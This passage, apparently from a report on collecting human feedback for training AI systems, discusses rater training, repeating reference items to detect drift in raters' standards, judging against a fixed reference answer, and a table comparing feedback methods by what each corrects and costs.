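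Changing the wording also means that new scores can't be compared with earlier ones. *CogEvol* therefore rescores all its comparison models whenever the reward changes. This is cheap with an AI judge, but human raters would have to be paid again for the same judgments.

### Training raters and repeating reference items

People can learn a standard from examples as well as from descriptions. In a typical training session, annotators score items whose scores experts have agreed on, see those scores and discuss the differences. In the threshold model, this moves everyone's thresholds towards the same places, which reduces generosity and disagreement. Training doesn't remove the noise in each judgment, and the thresholds can move again afterwards.

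Rating the same reference answers again later shows whether raters' standards have drifted. Suppose a team gives 10,000 five-star ratings a month, and 400 of them are for saved answers that the team also rated in January. In the report's first example, repeated ratings of the same answer have a standard deviation of about one star. The difference between two monthly averages for the saved answers then has a standard error of about 0.07 stars, small enough to detect a drift of a quarter of a star. The repeats take up 4% of the team's work.

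Raters may remember an answer and repeat their old score, which would hide drift. Kreutzer and colleagues split their 1,000 translations, 200 of which were repeats, into five sections and never put the same translation twice in one section. A longer gap between repeats and a larger pool of reference answers would help further.

Developers can also keep a reference answer on screen while people judge. If a rater compares every new answer with the same barely acceptable one, her generosity cancels out, and the result still shows whether the new answer is acceptable. This combines the main strengths of ratings and comparisons, but only for answers close to the reference in quality. An answer three units better wins 98% of the time, so further improvement barely changes the result. Developers then need a better reference, and must compare it with the old one to keep the results on the same scale.

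### Choosing between the methods

The table lists the problems each method can correct and the method's drawbacks. The last column shows whether an experiment trained a learner or only measured the feedback.

| Method | Helps with | Main cost | Tested in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Constant generosity, drift, the ceiling | No absolute level, little information about size | Yes, with mixed results against ratings |
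| Slider between two behaviours | The same, plus the size of differences | More effort, personal differences in slider use | Yes, with better predictions but no clear gain in behaviour |
| Reworded levels | Generosity and the ceiling | Trials of different wordings | No, only measurement |
| Anchored descriptions | Generosity, the ceiling, unclear standards | Writing them, and rescoring after every change | Used in training, but not tested separately |
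| Rater training | Generosity, differences between raters | Time from raters and experts | Not in these experiments |
| Repeated reference items | Detecting drift | A small share of all ratings | Not in these experiments |

Researchers could test the scale directly with existing methods. They could randomly assign people to use plain numbers or anchored descriptions, as in the labour market experiment, and train a separate copy of the same robot on each person's ratings, as Yu and colleagues did when they compared short and long scales. If the anchors help, the robots trained on anchored ratings should do the task better by a measure that doesn't depend on ratings.
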